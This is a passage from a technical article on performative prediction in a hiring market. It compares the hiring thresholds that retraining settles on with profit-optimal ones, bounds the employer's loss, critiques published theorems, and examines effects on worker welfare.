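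Farina and Perdomo prove that this happens very generally with no-regret online algorithms. An online algorithm updates a model after each new observation. Its regret is the difference between its total loss and the loss of the best single model in hindsight, and it is called no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero whatever the data. If one picks at random among the models that a no-regret algorithm has produced over T rounds, the resulting mixture is stable up to an error of regret divided by T, meaning that no single model would do better by more than this error on the data that the mixture generates. The proof needs no assumption about how the population responds, because no-regret algorithms already perform well against an opponent who chooses the data after seeing the model.

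Retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/T. An employer's profit on a single applicant does not meet this condition because it jumps at the threshold, but the average profit over a large cohort in the example market does. Pooling the data also removes the chaos at a = 4. Starting from 20%, the qualification rate moves to 64%, 97%, 96%, 85%, 80% and 78%, then approaches 75%, the rate at the stable threshold of 0.25.

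The result avoids the hardness theorem because it requires only a stable mixture of models, which is easier to find than a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo assume that people respond to the particular model drawn for them. This is a practical problem for hiring, because workers who decide years before they apply whether to train would have to know which threshold the employer had drawn. If they knew only the odds, they would respond to the average incentive gap, which would produce a different workforce. Farina and Perdomo also extend their result to populations that respond to the whole history of past models. This suits slow training better, but the guarantee then covers only the sequence of models the employer actually used.

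A no-regret guarantee also does not protect an employer from the zero-hiring trap. If an employer hires nobody, none of its applicants are qualified, and it has no regret because every other threshold would have lost money on those applicants. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge the general problem, citing cases in which the stable solutions are the worst available, and they leave open what conditions would make stable and optimal policies coincide.

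## Why does the settled threshold differ from the most profitable one, and in which direction?

When an employer raises its hiring threshold slightly, it stops hiring the people who score right at the old threshold, and it later changes how many workers train. Retraining the classifier accounts only for the first effect, so the threshold can settle at one level even when the effect on training would make a different level more profitable. In the Coate-Loury model, a single derivative shows when this happens and whether the settled threshold is too high or too low.

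### The selection effect and the workforce effect

Once workers have responded, the employer's profit per applicant is

U(θ) = p+ · π(θ) · TPR(θ) − p− · (1−π(θ)) · FPR(θ).

Its derivative has two parts:

U′(θ) = [p− · (1−π(θ)) · f₀(θ) − p+ · π(θ) · f₁(θ)] + π′(θ) · [p+ · TPR(θ) + p− · FPR(θ)].

The part before the plus sign is the selection effect. With the workforce held fixed, an employer that raises its threshold saves p− on each unqualified person it no longer hires and loses p+ on each qualified one.

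The rest is the workforce effect, which is the change in the qualification rate multiplied by the value of an extra qualified worker. When a worker qualifies, the employer gains p+ if it hires them, and it no longer risks losing p− by hiring them unqualified. This value is positive as long as the employer hires anyone.

For a small change in the threshold, these are the learning and steering effects from the first section. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) splits the gradient of a model's loss the same way, into the ordinary term and a "performative gradient".

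At a stable threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the selection effect is zero, which leaves

U′(θₛ) = π′(θₛ) · [p+ · TPR(θₛ) + p− · FPR(θₛ)].

Since the bracket is positive, moving the threshold in the direction that raises the qualification rate also raises profit. So the stable threshold θₛ cannot be optimal if the qualification rate is rising or falling there.

In the example market with a = 3, the stable threshold is one third. If the employer raises it by 0.01, it selects slightly worse from the existing workforce, which lowers profit by 0.0001 per applicant. But the qualification rate rises by about one percentage point, which raises profit by 0.0127 per applicant. The loss is small because the stable threshold is the most profitable one for the existing workforce, and a small move away from a maximum barely lowers profit. The qualification rate is not at a maximum there, so the same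 move changes it noticeably.

### Too lenient or too strict?

The slope of the qualification rate is

π′(θ) = w · g(w·D(θ)) · [f₀(θ) − f₁(θ)],

where g is the density of workers' costs. It can be zero because g is zero, meaning that no workers are at the margin of qualifying. Otherwise it is zero only where f₀ = f₁, at the peak of the incentive gap. The likelihood ratio there is one. A stable threshold has a likelihood ratio of (1−π)p−/(πp+), and setting this equal to one gives

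π = p− / (p+ + p−).

So if some workers are at the margin, a stable policy with some hiring can be optimal only if exactly this share of the workforce is qualified. With equal stakes the share is one half.

The same number, p−/(p+ + p−), is the employer's break-even probability. Hiring someone who is qualified with this probability neither gains nor loses money on average. At a stable threshold, the lowest-scoring person hired has exactly this probability of being qualified. Comparing that person with the average applicant shows whether the threshold is too high or too low to maximize profit.

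Suppose the share of qualified workers is above the break-even rate. The employer would then hire an applicant even without a test, and it uses the test to screen people out. An applicant who scores right at the threshold is less likely to be qualified than the average applicant, so raising the threshold widens the incentive gap and more people train. The stable threshold is therefore too low, and a slightly higher one would raise both the share of qualified workers and profit.

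If the share of qualified workers is below the break-even rate, the employer would reject an untested applicant. A score at the threshold is then evidence in the applicant's favour, and raising the threshold would mostly exclude people who had trained. The stable threshold is too strict in this case, and lowering it slightly would raise both the share of qualified workers and profit.

Whether the stable policy is too strict or too lenient therefore depends heavily on what a bad hire costs relative to what a good hire earns. If a bad hire costs nine times what a good hire earns, the break-even rate is 90%, and a stable policy with an 80% qualified workforce is too strict. If a good hire earns nine times what a bad one costs, the break-even rate is 10%, and a stable policy with only 20% qualified is too lenient.

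The same market can have one stable threshold that is too strict and another that is too lenient. In the previous section's market with the faulty test, the optimal threshold is 0.47, with 60% of workers qualified. The two stable policies with some hiring have thresholds of 0.93, with 16% qualified, and 0.40, with 58% qualified.

### How far does the local result reach?

A derivative describes only small changes, so it can't show how far to move the threshold and can miss a better policy some distance away. Suppose the job is worth $30,000, 60% of workers have training costs spread between zero and $10,000, and everyone else would have to pay $14,800. With the example market's scores and stakes, 0.4 is a stable threshold. Qualifying is worth $14,400 there, so only the 60% with lower costs train. A small change in the threshold wouldn't change who trains and would only make selection worse.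 But at 0.5 qualifying is worth $15,000, so everyone trains, and profit per applicant rises from 0.36 to 0.75.

The direction of the error nevertheless holds for large changes too. Write U(θ; π) again for the profit from using threshold θ on a workforce with a share π qualified. If the optimal policy earns more than a stable one, then

U(θₒ; π(θₒ)) > U(θₛ; π(θₛ)) ≥ U(θₒ; π(θₛ)).

The second inequality holds because a stable threshold is the most profitable one for its own workforce. Together, the inequalities imply that θₒ earns more on the workforce it produces than it would on the stable policy's workforce. Since the threshold is the same in both cases, the difference must come from the workforce, so π(θₒ) is higher than π(θₛ). An optimal policy that earns more than a stable one therefore always has a more qualified workforce.

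Because π(θ) is hump-shaped, the direction depends on where the stable threshold lies relative to the peak of the incentive gap. If it lies below the peak, every lower threshold produces a workforce that is no better, so the optimum must lie above the stable threshold. If it lies above the peak, the optimum must lie below the stable threshold. If it lies at the peak, no other threshold produces a better workforce, so the stable policy is optimal.

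Somerstep and colleagues reach the same conclusion about qualification in a different way, under conditions on the wage, the stakes and the test. They show that the share of qualified workers at a stable policy cannot exceed a ceiling, which is low when good hires are very valuable. They then show that some other threshold earns more than any policy that leaves the share below this ceiling. Their claim in the low-wage theorem, that qualification is strictly higher at the optimum than at a stable policy for any positive wage, is too strong. If the wage is so low that no threshold makes money, hiring nobody is both stable and optimal, and both qualification rates are zero. This happens, for example, with score densities of 0.5 + x and 1.5 − x, p+ = 2, p− = 0.05, and a wage equal to 3% of the highest training cost, which meet the theorem's stated conditions.

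Someone who cared only about how many people qualify would choose the threshold where the incentive gap peaks. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, study a court that commits to a standard of evidence in order to minimise crime. The best standard maximises the difference between a guilty and an innocent person's chance of conviction, and does not depend on how common crime is. The crime rate would help the court judge individual cases, but no defendant controls it, so using it only weakens the incentive to obey the law. An employer also loses money on hiring mistakes, so its most profitable threshold generally differs from the peak.

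### The optimal threshold in the example market

In the example market the profit formula simplifies to

U(θ) = (1−θ)² · (2aθ − 1),

and its derivative is

U′(θ) = 2(1−θ) · (1 + a − 3aθ).

If a is above one half, profit is highest at

θₒ = (1+a)/(3a).

The stable threshold with some hiring is 1/a and exists only when a is above 1. It equals the most profitable threshold only at a = 2, where half the workforce is qualified, as the break-even rule requires.

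| Response strength a | Stable threshold | Qualified at the stable policy | Optimal threshold | Qualified at the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 (no hiring) | 0% | 0.75 | 15% |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.60 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.44 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.42 | 97% |

The stable threshold is too strict when a is below 2 and too lenient when a is above 2. In every row where the stable and optimal thresholds differ, the optimal one lies between the stable one and the peak at 0.5. At a = 3, for example, raising the threshold from 0.44 to 0.5 would add only one percentage point to the qualification rate, and the employer would lose more by turning away qualified people than it would gain from that increase.

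The stable threshold also falls much more than the optimal one as *a* rises from 1.25 to 4. It drops from 0.80 to 0.25, because an employer who retrains the classifier responds to each improvement in the workforce by lowering the threshold. The optimal threshold drops only from 0.60 to 0.42, because lowering it further would undo part of the improvement.

The first row is a market in which retraining always ends with no hiring. An employer that held its threshold at 0.75 would keep 15% of the workforce qualified and make a small profit indefinitely. (If a is one half or less, no threshold makes money, and hiring nobody is optimal as well as stable.)

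The workforce effect vanishes for a different reason at the zero-hiring point, where the employer gains nothing from a better workforce because it hires nobody. In the example market the selection effect is also zero there, so the profit curve is flat at θ = 1 even when other thresholds earn more. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a prediction problem in which the loss curve is likewise flat at the only stable point, even though other models do better. In one version, the model is a number θ, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches zero. But the loss after the outcome has responded is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst model available.

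### Why profit and accuracy give different answers

The workforce effect favours more qualification because the employer maximises profit. It might not if the employer maximised accuracy, the share of applicants classified correctly. With equal stakes of 1, accuracy equals profit plus 1 − π, the share of applicants who are unqualified. That share is constant for a given workforce, so retraining for accuracy leads to the same thresholds and the same stable policies as retraining for profit.

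The most accurate policy can be very different from the most profitable one. In the example market, the most accurate policy is to hire nobody, because then nobody qualifies and all the rejections are correct. The most profitable policy at a = 3 classifies only 77% of applicants correctly.

*Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) studies a model with the same incentive gap, where some people, 16% of the population in its example, would comply with the desired behaviour even without a reward. The most accurate rule that rewards high scores leads 91% to comply and classifies 85% of people correctly. A rule that rewards only very low scores reduces compliance to 7% but classifies 87% correctly, because almost everyone then behaves the same way. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) had already shown that the most accurate rule may reward the people less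 likely to have behaved well.

A profit-maximising employer has no such reason to reward low scores. Penn and Patty prove that the best committed rule is always a single threshold, even when complicated or random rules are available, and they give conditions under which an employer never gains by rewarding low scores to discourage compliance. A profit-maximising employer meets these conditions because it prefers the workers it hires to be qualified and is indifferent to whether those it rejects are. Maximising accuracy does not meet them, because rejecting an unqualified person counts as a success and rejecting a qualified one counts as an error.

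### Commitment when people game the data

Decision-makers who face gaming can also do better by committing to a rule that is not a fixed point of retraining. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show this for a designer who wants to match each person's allocation to a hidden characteristic. For example, a college might want to match scholarships to students' academic preparation, using a test that some students can get coaching for.

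In their model a student's score is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the student's preparation and γ is the student's ability to game the test. The number m measures how easy the test is to manipulate, and β is the weight that the college's award places on the score. The award is βx plus a constant. A larger weight encourages more gaming, and because students differ in how well they game, the score becomes a noisier measure of preparation.

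The college's average squared error has two sources. Information loss is the error that would remain if the college made the best linear use of the scores. Misallocation loss is the additional error from using them differently. At a fixed point, the award is the best linear response to the scores it produces, so misallocation loss is zero.

Suppose m = 1 and preparation and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The fixed-point weight is then 0.68, but the optimal weight is 0.59. Moving to the optimum lowers information loss from 0.32 to 0.26 and adds a misallocation loss of only 0.03. If the college then ran a regression on the new scores, it would get a weight of 0.74.

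The reasoning is similar to that for hiring. A small move away from the fixed point adds almost no loss from misallocation but reduces gaming. The direction is different, though. Frankel and Kartik prove that the optimal weight is below every positive fixed point, so in their model the decision-maker should always rely less on the data. In the Coate-Loury market, the employer may need to be stricter or more lenient, depending on whether the workforce is above or below the break-even rate.

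Commitment lets the college make its students' scores more informative, while it lets the employer change how many workers are qualified. The college cannot change how well prepared its students are. The score densities in the employer's model are fixed, so the employer cannot change how informative its test is. If all students were equally good at gaming, the college would gain nothing from commitment, because it could subtract the same amount from every score.

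Frankel and Kartik discuss two changes that can reverse their result. First, the designer may value gaming ability itself, perhaps because a student who prepares well for tests will also prepare well for later courses. In the uncorrelated case with m = 1, the optimal weight rises above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to match. Second, the designer may want people to put in effort, as a firm does when the effort produces something useful. This second case is closer to the Coate-Loury employer, which profits when workers respond to its rule by becoming qualified.

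When people can either comply or cheat, the best rule may not be a threshold. Penn and Patty give an example in which cheating produces scores almost as good as real compliance. The most accurate threshold leads 35% of people to cheat. A rule that rejects only a middle band of scores, and accepts those above and below it, reduces cheating to 21% and raises accuracy from 61% to 62%. Accepting some low scores makes doing nothing more attractive, so some people who would have cheated do nothing instead.

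## How much can the employer lose by settling, and when is the loss small?

An employer that settles at a stable policy may lose none of the profit it could have made, or all of it. In the example market, the loss depends on the response strength a. The table gives profit per applicant, in units of what a good hire earns. Where several policies are stable, it shows the one with some hiring.

| Response strength a | Stable threshold | Qualified | Stable profit | Optimal threshold | Qualified | Optimal profit | Share of profit lost |
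|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 (no hiring) | 0% | 0 | 0.75 | 15% | 0.0125 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.028 | 0.61 | 29% | 0.071 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0% |
| 2.8 | 0.36 | 64% | 0.413 | 0.45 | 69% | 0.460 | 10% |

Putting the two thresholds into the profit formula gives an optimal profit of (2a−1)³/(27a²) when a is above one half, and a stable profit of (1−1/a)² when a is above 1. Below those values each profit is zero. For a of 1 or more, subtracting one from the other gives

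loss = (a−2)² · (8a−7) / (27a²).

The loss is tiny when a is near 2 because of the squared term. By settling, the employer gives up at most about 5% of its profit when a is between about 1.7 and 2.5, and 29% when a = 4.

When a is between one half and 1, the employer loses all the profit it could have made, because retraining is certain to end with no hiring even though a profitable policy exists. The loss is small because even the best policy in this range earns at most 1/27 of the value of a good hire per applicant, or about $740 if a good hire earns the employer $20,000. At a = 4, the employer loses a much smaller share of its profit, but the loss is about $4,600 per applicant.

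Above a = 3, an employer that keeps retraining on its latest applicants never settles, and it earns less on average than it would at the stable policy. At a = 3.2 its profit alternates between 0.56 and 0.18, averaging 0.37, while the stable policy would earn 0.47 and the optimal one 0.57. At a = 4, where the thresholds are chaotic, its long-run average profit is only 0.125, compared with 0.56 at the stable policy and 0.79 at the optimal one. About two thirds of the shortfall from the optimal profit at a = 4 comes from failing to settle.

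### High wages and valuable hires

The example market has equal stakes. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the loss can be large when good hires are worth much more than bad ones cost. They make two assumptions about the test:

- At some threshold θ̃, the incentive gap is greater than a number δ₁, so the test separates qualified from unqualified workers to some extent.
- The likelihood ratio is greater than a positive number δ₂ at every score, so no score proves that a worker is unqualified.

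Their high-wage theorem also requires

w > M/δ₁ and p+ > p−/(δ₁δ₂),

where M is the highest cost of qualifying. It concludes that a stable policy earns at most 1/(1+δ₁) of the optimal profit.

The proof first shows that a stable policy cannot have many qualified workers. At a stable threshold with some hiring, the likelihood ratio equals (1−πₛ)p−/(πₛp+), where πₛ is the qualified share. The ratio is greater than δ₂, and rearranging gives

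πₛ < p− / (p+δ₂ + p−).

If the qualified share were above this ceiling, even workers with the lowest score would be worth hiring. The employer would then hire everybody, so nobody would train.

This also limits profit. An employer that hired every qualified applicant and no others would earn p+πₛ, so

U(θₛ) < p+p− / (p+δ₂ + p−).

The right side is always below p−/δ₂, no matter how much a good hire is worth. As p+ rises, the employer becomes less selective, and the share of qualified workers falls by enough to cancel the gain.

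Now suppose the employer commits to θ̃ instead. Qualifying is then worth more than wδ₁ to a worker, which is more than M, so everyone qualifies. The employer earns p+ · TPR(θ̃), which is more than p+δ₁, and the optimal policy earns at least as much. Dividing the bound on stable profit by p+δ₁ gives

U(θₛ) / U(θₒ) < p− / [δ₁(p+δ₂ + p−)].

The condition on p+ makes p+δ₂ greater than p−/δ₁, and substituting this gives the stated limit of 1/(1+δ₁).

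The last substitution in the proof makes the theorem much weaker than it could be. The stated limit does not depend on the stakes and is always more than one half, but the ratio before the substitution tends to zero as p+ grows relative to p−. For example, when δ₁ = 0.5, δ₂ = 0.2, p+ = 100 and p− = 1, the theorem limits a stable policy to 67% of the optimal profit, although the ratio in its proof is below 9.5%.

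The proof also has a harmless gap. Somerstep and colleagues assume that a stable threshold cannot be at either end of the scale, but they overlook the one at which the employer hires no one. The employer earns nothing there, so the bound still holds.

The paper explains the theorem with the extreme case in which a bad hire costs nothing. A reactive employer then hires everyone whenever anyone is qualified, so nobody has a reason to train. An employer that anticipates this can do better by turning some people away.

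The two assumptions about the test limit the stakes for which the theorem holds. If the likelihood ratio is at least δ₂ everywhere, qualified applicants fall below any threshold at least δ₂ times as often as unqualified ones, so the incentive gap cannot exceed 1 − δ₂. This means δ₁ and δ₂ add up to less than 1, and their product is below one quarter. The theorem therefore applies only if a good hire earns more than four times what a bad one costs.

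The earlier market with the faulty test, in which one score in five is random, can meet the conditions. Its incentive gap peaks at 0.4 and its likelihood ratio never falls below one ninth, so we can take δ₁ = 0.39 and δ₂ = 0.11. Suppose the wage is 2.6 times the highest training cost and a good hire earns 30 times what a bad one costs. By the theorem, a stable policy earns at most 72% of the optimal profit, and the ratio in the proof lowers this bound to 60%. The best stable policy actually earns 19%. It hires anyone who scores above 0.04, and 18% of workers qualify, compared with 98% under the optimal threshold of 0.38.

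Retraining does even worse in this market because it moves away from that stable policy. If 17% of workers are qualified at the start, then 20%, 10% and 58% are qualified in the next three rounds. The employer then hires everyone, so nobody trains, and from then on it hires nobody.

### The low-wage theorem

Somerstep and colleagues have a second theorem for lower wages, at which some workers may not qualify even at θ̃. It keeps the two assumptions about the test. As printed, it also requires a positive wage and

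p+ > max(1, p− · π(θ̃)/(1−π(θ̃))) and δ₁δ₂ > p−.

The stated conclusion about profit is only that a stable policy earns no more than the optimal one, which is true by definition. The proof is meant to establish the stronger claim that θ̃ earns strictly more than any stable policy.

As before, a stable policy earns less than p−/δ₂. The condition δ₁δ₂ > p− puts this below δ₁, so it would be enough to show that θ̃ earns more than δ₁. Somerstep and colleagues use the inequality

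p+ · π(θ̃) > p− · (1−π(θ̃)),

which they take from the theorem's conditions. But it requires p+ to exceed p−(1−π(θ̃))/π(θ̃), and the printed condition has this fraction upside down.

The printed condition that p+ exceed 1 is also not enough unless everyone qualifies. Given the inequality, the profit at θ̃ is greater than p+π(θ̃)δ₁, and this lower bound is at least δ₁ only if p+π(θ̃) is at least 1.

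A single condition can repair the argument:

p+ · π(θ̃) > p−/(δ₁δ₂).

This condition implies the inequality above and also implies that the profit at θ̃ is greater than p−/δ₂, which is more than any stable policy earns. If everyone qualifies at θ̃, it becomes the high-wage theorem's condition on p+. It also does not depend on the units of profit, whereas the printed conditions compare p+ with 1 and p− with δ₁δ₂, so they can hold or fail depending on whether the employer counts in dollars or thousands of dollars.

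The repaired condition sets a lower limit on the wage, since enough workers have to qualify at θ̃. In the previous section's market, the wage was 3% of the highest training cost, and hiring nobody was both stable and optimal. That market meets the printed conditions but fails the repaired one, which would require a wage of more than 1.2 times the highest training cost. That is low only compared with the high-wage theorem, which would require 4 times. The repaired condition is also stricter than necessary, because the employer in that market can make money once the wage is above about 6% of the highest training cost.

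### Unequal stakes in the example market

Neither theorem covers the example market, because it has no positive δ₂. An employer in this market hires everyone only if the whole workforce is qualified, and the limits on stable qualification and profit disappear.

The loss from settling is still large when good hires are valuable. Suppose a = 3 and a good hire earns 100 times what a bad one costs. The stable policy with some hiring has a threshold of 0.05, and 15% of workers are qualified. The optimal threshold is 0.39, with 71% qualified. Settling costs the employer 76% of its profit, compared with 14% when a good hire earns as much as a bad one costs. As good hires become more valuable, stable profit grows only about as fast as the square root of p+, while optimal profit grows in proportion to p+.

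The loss can also be large when bad hires are expensive, a case that the theorems of Somerstep and colleagues leave out. If a stays at 3 but a bad hire costs nine times what a good one earns the employer, hiring nobody is the only stable policy, and retraining leads to it from any starting workforce. Yet a threshold of 0.59 would lead 73% of workers to qualify and would make a small profit per applicant, about 6% of what a good hire earns. The profit is small because even a few bad hires cost so much.

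### Are stable and optimal policies usually close?

In the general theory of performative prediction, the standard answer is a bound by Perdomo and colleagues on the distance between the two policies. It applies to any model that someone fits by minimising a loss, on three conditions. The population has sensitivity ε, the loss is strongly convex with constant γ, and a one-unit change in the data changes the loss by at most L. Then every stable point and every optimal point satisfy

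|θₒ − θₛ| ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model is the best one for its own data, and the loss is strongly curved, so the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least γd²/2. But the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's is on its own. The optimal model's loss must therefore be at least γd²/2 lower on its own data than on the stable model's data. The two populations differ by at most εd, so this difference in loss is at most Lεd. Dividing γd²/2 ≤ Lεd by d gives the bound.

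Perdomo and colleagues can bound the excess loss itself if the response is also weak enough for their convergence theorem to apply. Retraining then reaches a stable model whose loss is at most 2Lε(K + Lε)/γ above the minimum, where K is the most the loss can change when the model changes by one unit. They describe this as approximately minimising the loss.

This is a good description of their coin example. With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable and optimal forecasts of 75% and 83% have average squared errors of 0.188 and 0.183, so settling raises the error by only 2%. The exact difference is

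μ²ε² / [(1−2ε)(1−ε)²].

For a weak response, halving ε therefore cuts the loss from settling to about a quarter.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants who game their features. With two features, retraining settled close to the optimal model when applicants responded weakly to the model, but it oscillated and never settled when they responded strongly.

In the hiring example, however, the distance bound is not informative. If we treat the qualification rate as the data again, ε is a and γ is 2. Raising the rate by one unit changes profit by TPR(θ) + FPR(θ), which is at most 2, so L is also 2 and the bound is 2a. Thresholds between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart, so the bound is informative only when a is below one half. In that case, no threshold makes money, and hiring nobody is both stable and optimal.

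Miller and colleagues show that the bound can be equally uninformative when settling is disastrous. In the general form of their example from the previous section, the model is a number θ between −R and R, the outcome is z = εθ, and the loss is γθ²/2 − βθz. Here β measures how strongly the outcome affects the slope of the loss. After the outcome has responded, the loss is

(γ/2 − εβ) · θ².

The only stable model is θ = 0, unless ε is exactly γ/β. If ε is below γ/(2β), the coefficient is positive and the stable model is also the best one. Above that value, the coefficient is negative and the stable model is the worst one available.

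Retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ each round, so θ converges to zero whenever ε is below γ/β. If ε is also above γ/(2β), zero is the worst model. With ε = 0.75 and β = γ = 1, the stable model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by R²/4. This gap is 0.25 when R is 1 and 25 when R is 10, and it grows without bound as R increases.

The distance bound still holds in this example, but it doesn't help. L equals βR, so the bound is 2βεR/γ, which is more than R when ε is above γ/(2β), and every model is within R of the stable one anyway. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the bound in their survey as the answer to how well a stable point approximates the optimal one, but it is of little use until one has worked out L for the specific problem.

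In the hiring example, β and γ are both 2, so the same range of ε runs from γ/(2β) = 1/2 to γ/β = 1. When a is in this range, retraining is certain to end in zero hiring, although some threshold would make money. Every threshold close to 1 earns more than hiring nobody, so zero hiring is the worst policy nearby, though not overall, because low thresholds lose money.

Better retraining methods do not reduce this loss. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026), which studies retraining methods that guard against errors in the estimated population, calls the distance between the stable and optimal policies irreducible and independent of the algorithm. This is right for methods that look for a stable point, because a faster or more robust one reaches the same policy. To avoid the loss, the employer has to aim for a different policy.

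### When is the loss small?

In the Coate-Loury model, the employer's loss depends on how much better the workforce could be. Because a stable threshold is the best one for its own workforce, the loss from settling is no more than the difference between what the optimal threshold earns on its own workforce and what it would earn on the stable policy's workforce:

U(θₒ) − U(θₛ) ≤ [π(θₒ) − π(θₛ)] · [p+ · TPR(θₒ) + p− · FPR(θₒ)].

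The employer loses at most the number of extra workers who would have qualified under the optimal policy, multiplied by what each is worth to the employer. In the example market with a = 2.8, the share of qualified workers is five percentage points higher under the optimal policy. The bound on the loss is 0.056, and the actual loss is 0.047.

The loss is zero if no threshold could produce a better workforce than the stable policy does. This happens at a = 2 because the stable threshold is exactly at the peak of the incentive gap. A real market would meet that condition only by coincidence, but the loss is also zero in two other situations.

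#### A perfect or nearly perfect test

Liu and colleagues found that with a perfect test, a share G(w) of workers qualify if the employer hires at all. No policy could lead more people to qualify, and the employer makes no mistakes, so this stable policy is optimal. Somerstep and colleagues rule out perfect tests with their assumption about δ₂, which they add so that stable and optimal policies will differ.

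Zero hiring remains an equilibrium even with a perfect test, but the employer has no reason to stay there. Switching to hiring anyone who passes carries no risk, because unqualified people never pass.

For nearly perfect tests, Liu and colleagues assume that stakes are equal and that some rule misclassifies at most a share e of qualified workers and at most a share e of unqualified ones. They also assume that the starting qualification rate is between s and 1−s, for some s below one half, and that G(w), the rate a perfect test would produce, is in the same range with a small margin at the lower end. Retraining then leads to a qualification rate of at least G(w(1−e/s)), the rate a perfect test would produce if the wage w were lower by the fraction e/s.

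The proof goes round by round. When a share π of workers is qualified, the accurate rule would earn at least π−e, so the rule the employer picks must earn at least that much. A rule with a small incentive gap could do so only if nearly everyone or nearly no one was qualified. For π between s and 1−s, the gap must be at least 1−e/s. A share of at least G(w(1−e/s)) of workers therefore qualifies in the next round, and the assumptions about G(w) keep this new share between s and 1−s. The same reasoning then applies to every later round.

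Liu and colleagues state the result in terms of qualification, but it also limits how much profit the employer can lose. Suppose e is 1%, s is 20%, costs are uniform, and a perfect test would lead 60% of workers to qualify. Retraining then leads to a workforce that is at least 57% qualified. If retraining settles, the employer earns at least 0.56 per applicant, because it could always earn that much by using the accurate rule. No policy can earn more than 0.60, so the employer loses at most 7% of the optimal profit.

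The condition on the starting point is necessary because even a nearly perfect test does not lead an employer that already hires nobody to start hiring. Suppose a pass-or-fail test misclassifies 1% of qualified workers and 1% of unqualified workers. If fewer than 1% of applicants are qualified, most of those who pass are unqualified, and the employer hires nobody. If more than 99% are qualified, most of those who fail are qualified, and the employer hires everybody. Nobody trains in either case.

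A test can be less accurate than this and still make the loss small. Suppose the wage is 80% of the highest training cost. With the example market's test, a threshold of one half misjudges a quarter of the workers of each type, and settling costs the employer 9% of its profit. If the score densities are instead 5x⁴ and 5(1−x)⁴, the same threshold misjudges only 3%, and settling costs less than 1% of profit. The better test matters more than the choice between policies, because it raises profit from about 0.15 to 0.72.

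#### No workers at the margin

If the hiring threshold has no effect on who qualifies, retraining costs the employer nothing. Perdomo and colleagues note that stable and optimal models coincide whenever the data do not respond to the model, and that both then equal the model that ordinary machine learning would choose. (An employer too small to influence anyone's decision to train is in the same position.)

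The loss from settling isn't necessarily small just because small changes in the threshold have no effect. In the previous section's example, small changes to the stable threshold didn't affect any worker's decision to train, but a threshold of 0.5 led the other 40% of workers, whose training cost $14,800, to qualify as well. Suppose instead that training costs this group $20,000. The job is worth $30,000 and the incentive gap never exceeds one half, so qualifying is never worth more than $15,000 and this group never trains. No threshold can then raise the qualified share above 60%, and the stable policy is optimal.

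The loss is also small when workers respond weakly to the employer's policy and many would be qualified anyway. In the example market with a = 0.8, the employer loses all its profit by settling, because every qualified worker trained in response to its policy. In the earlier variant of this market, where a fifth of workers are qualified at no cost, retraining settles at a threshold of 0.66, with 34% of workers qualified and a profit of 0.119. The optimal threshold of 0.60 raises the qualified share to 35% and the profit to 0.123, so the employer loses about 3% of its profit by settling.

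## Are workers better off under the optimal policy?

An optimal policy that earns more than a stable one also has a better-qualified workforce, but the workers can still be worse off. They pay for their own training and earn the wage only if they get the job, so their welfare in the usual economic sense is the wage they can expect minus what they spend on qualifying. In the theoretical part of their paper, Somerstep and colleagues instead measure the welfare of the labour force by the share of workers who are skilled, and so conclude that the workers gain too.

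### Every worker prefers a lower threshold

A worker whose training would cost c picks the better of two options, so that worker's welfare is the larger of

w · TPR(θ) − c and w · FPR(θ).

A higher threshold lowers both the true and false positive rates but leaves w and c unchanged. This makes both training and not training worse for every worker, whatever their training costs, so every worker is worse off. Workers therefore gain from the optimal policy only when its threshold is lower than the stable policy's, which happens when the stable policy is too strict.

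A higher threshold can lead more people to train, but only because it makes them worse off if they don't.

Averaged over all workers, welfare W changes with the threshold at the rate

W′(θ) = −w · [π(θ) · f₁(θ) + (1−π(θ)) · f₀(θ)].

The bracket is the density of applicants who score right at the threshold, so workers as a group lose exactly the wages of the people the employer stops hiring. The change in how many workers train does not appear in the formula because a worker on the verge of training is equally well off whether or not they train.

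Welfare in this sense would by itself be a poor guide to hiring, because it is highest when the employer hires everybody. Nobody then trains, and the employer loses money on every applicant.

### Gains and losses in the example market

In the example market, average welfare works out as

W(θ) = w · (1−θ)² · (1 + aθ²).

In the table, the highest training cost M is 1, so the wage is a/2 and welfare is in multiples of M. As before, the table shows the stable policy with some hiring if one exists.

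| Response strength a | Stable threshold | Share hired | Worker welfare | Optimal threshold | Share hired | Worker welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 (no hiring) | 0% | 0 | 0.75 | 12% | 0.036 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 7% | 0.031 | 0.61 | 29% | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.375 |
| 2.8 | 0.36 | 71% | 0.785 | 0.45 | 64% | 0.660 |

At a = 1.2, the optimal policy benefits both the employer and workers. The employer's profit more than doubles and workers' welfare more than quadruples, because the employer hires about four times as many people. At a = 2.8, the employer gains but workers lose. The share of workers who are qualified rises from 64% to 69%, but fewer people get jobs and more pay for training.

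Suppose training costs run up to $20,000, so that a = 2.8 means a wage of $28,000. Moving from the stable to the optimal threshold then affects three groups of workers:

- The 64% who train under either policy lose about $2,200 each, because their chance of getting the job falls from 87% to 80%.
- The 31% who train under neither policy lose about $3,200 each, because their chance falls from 41% to 30%.
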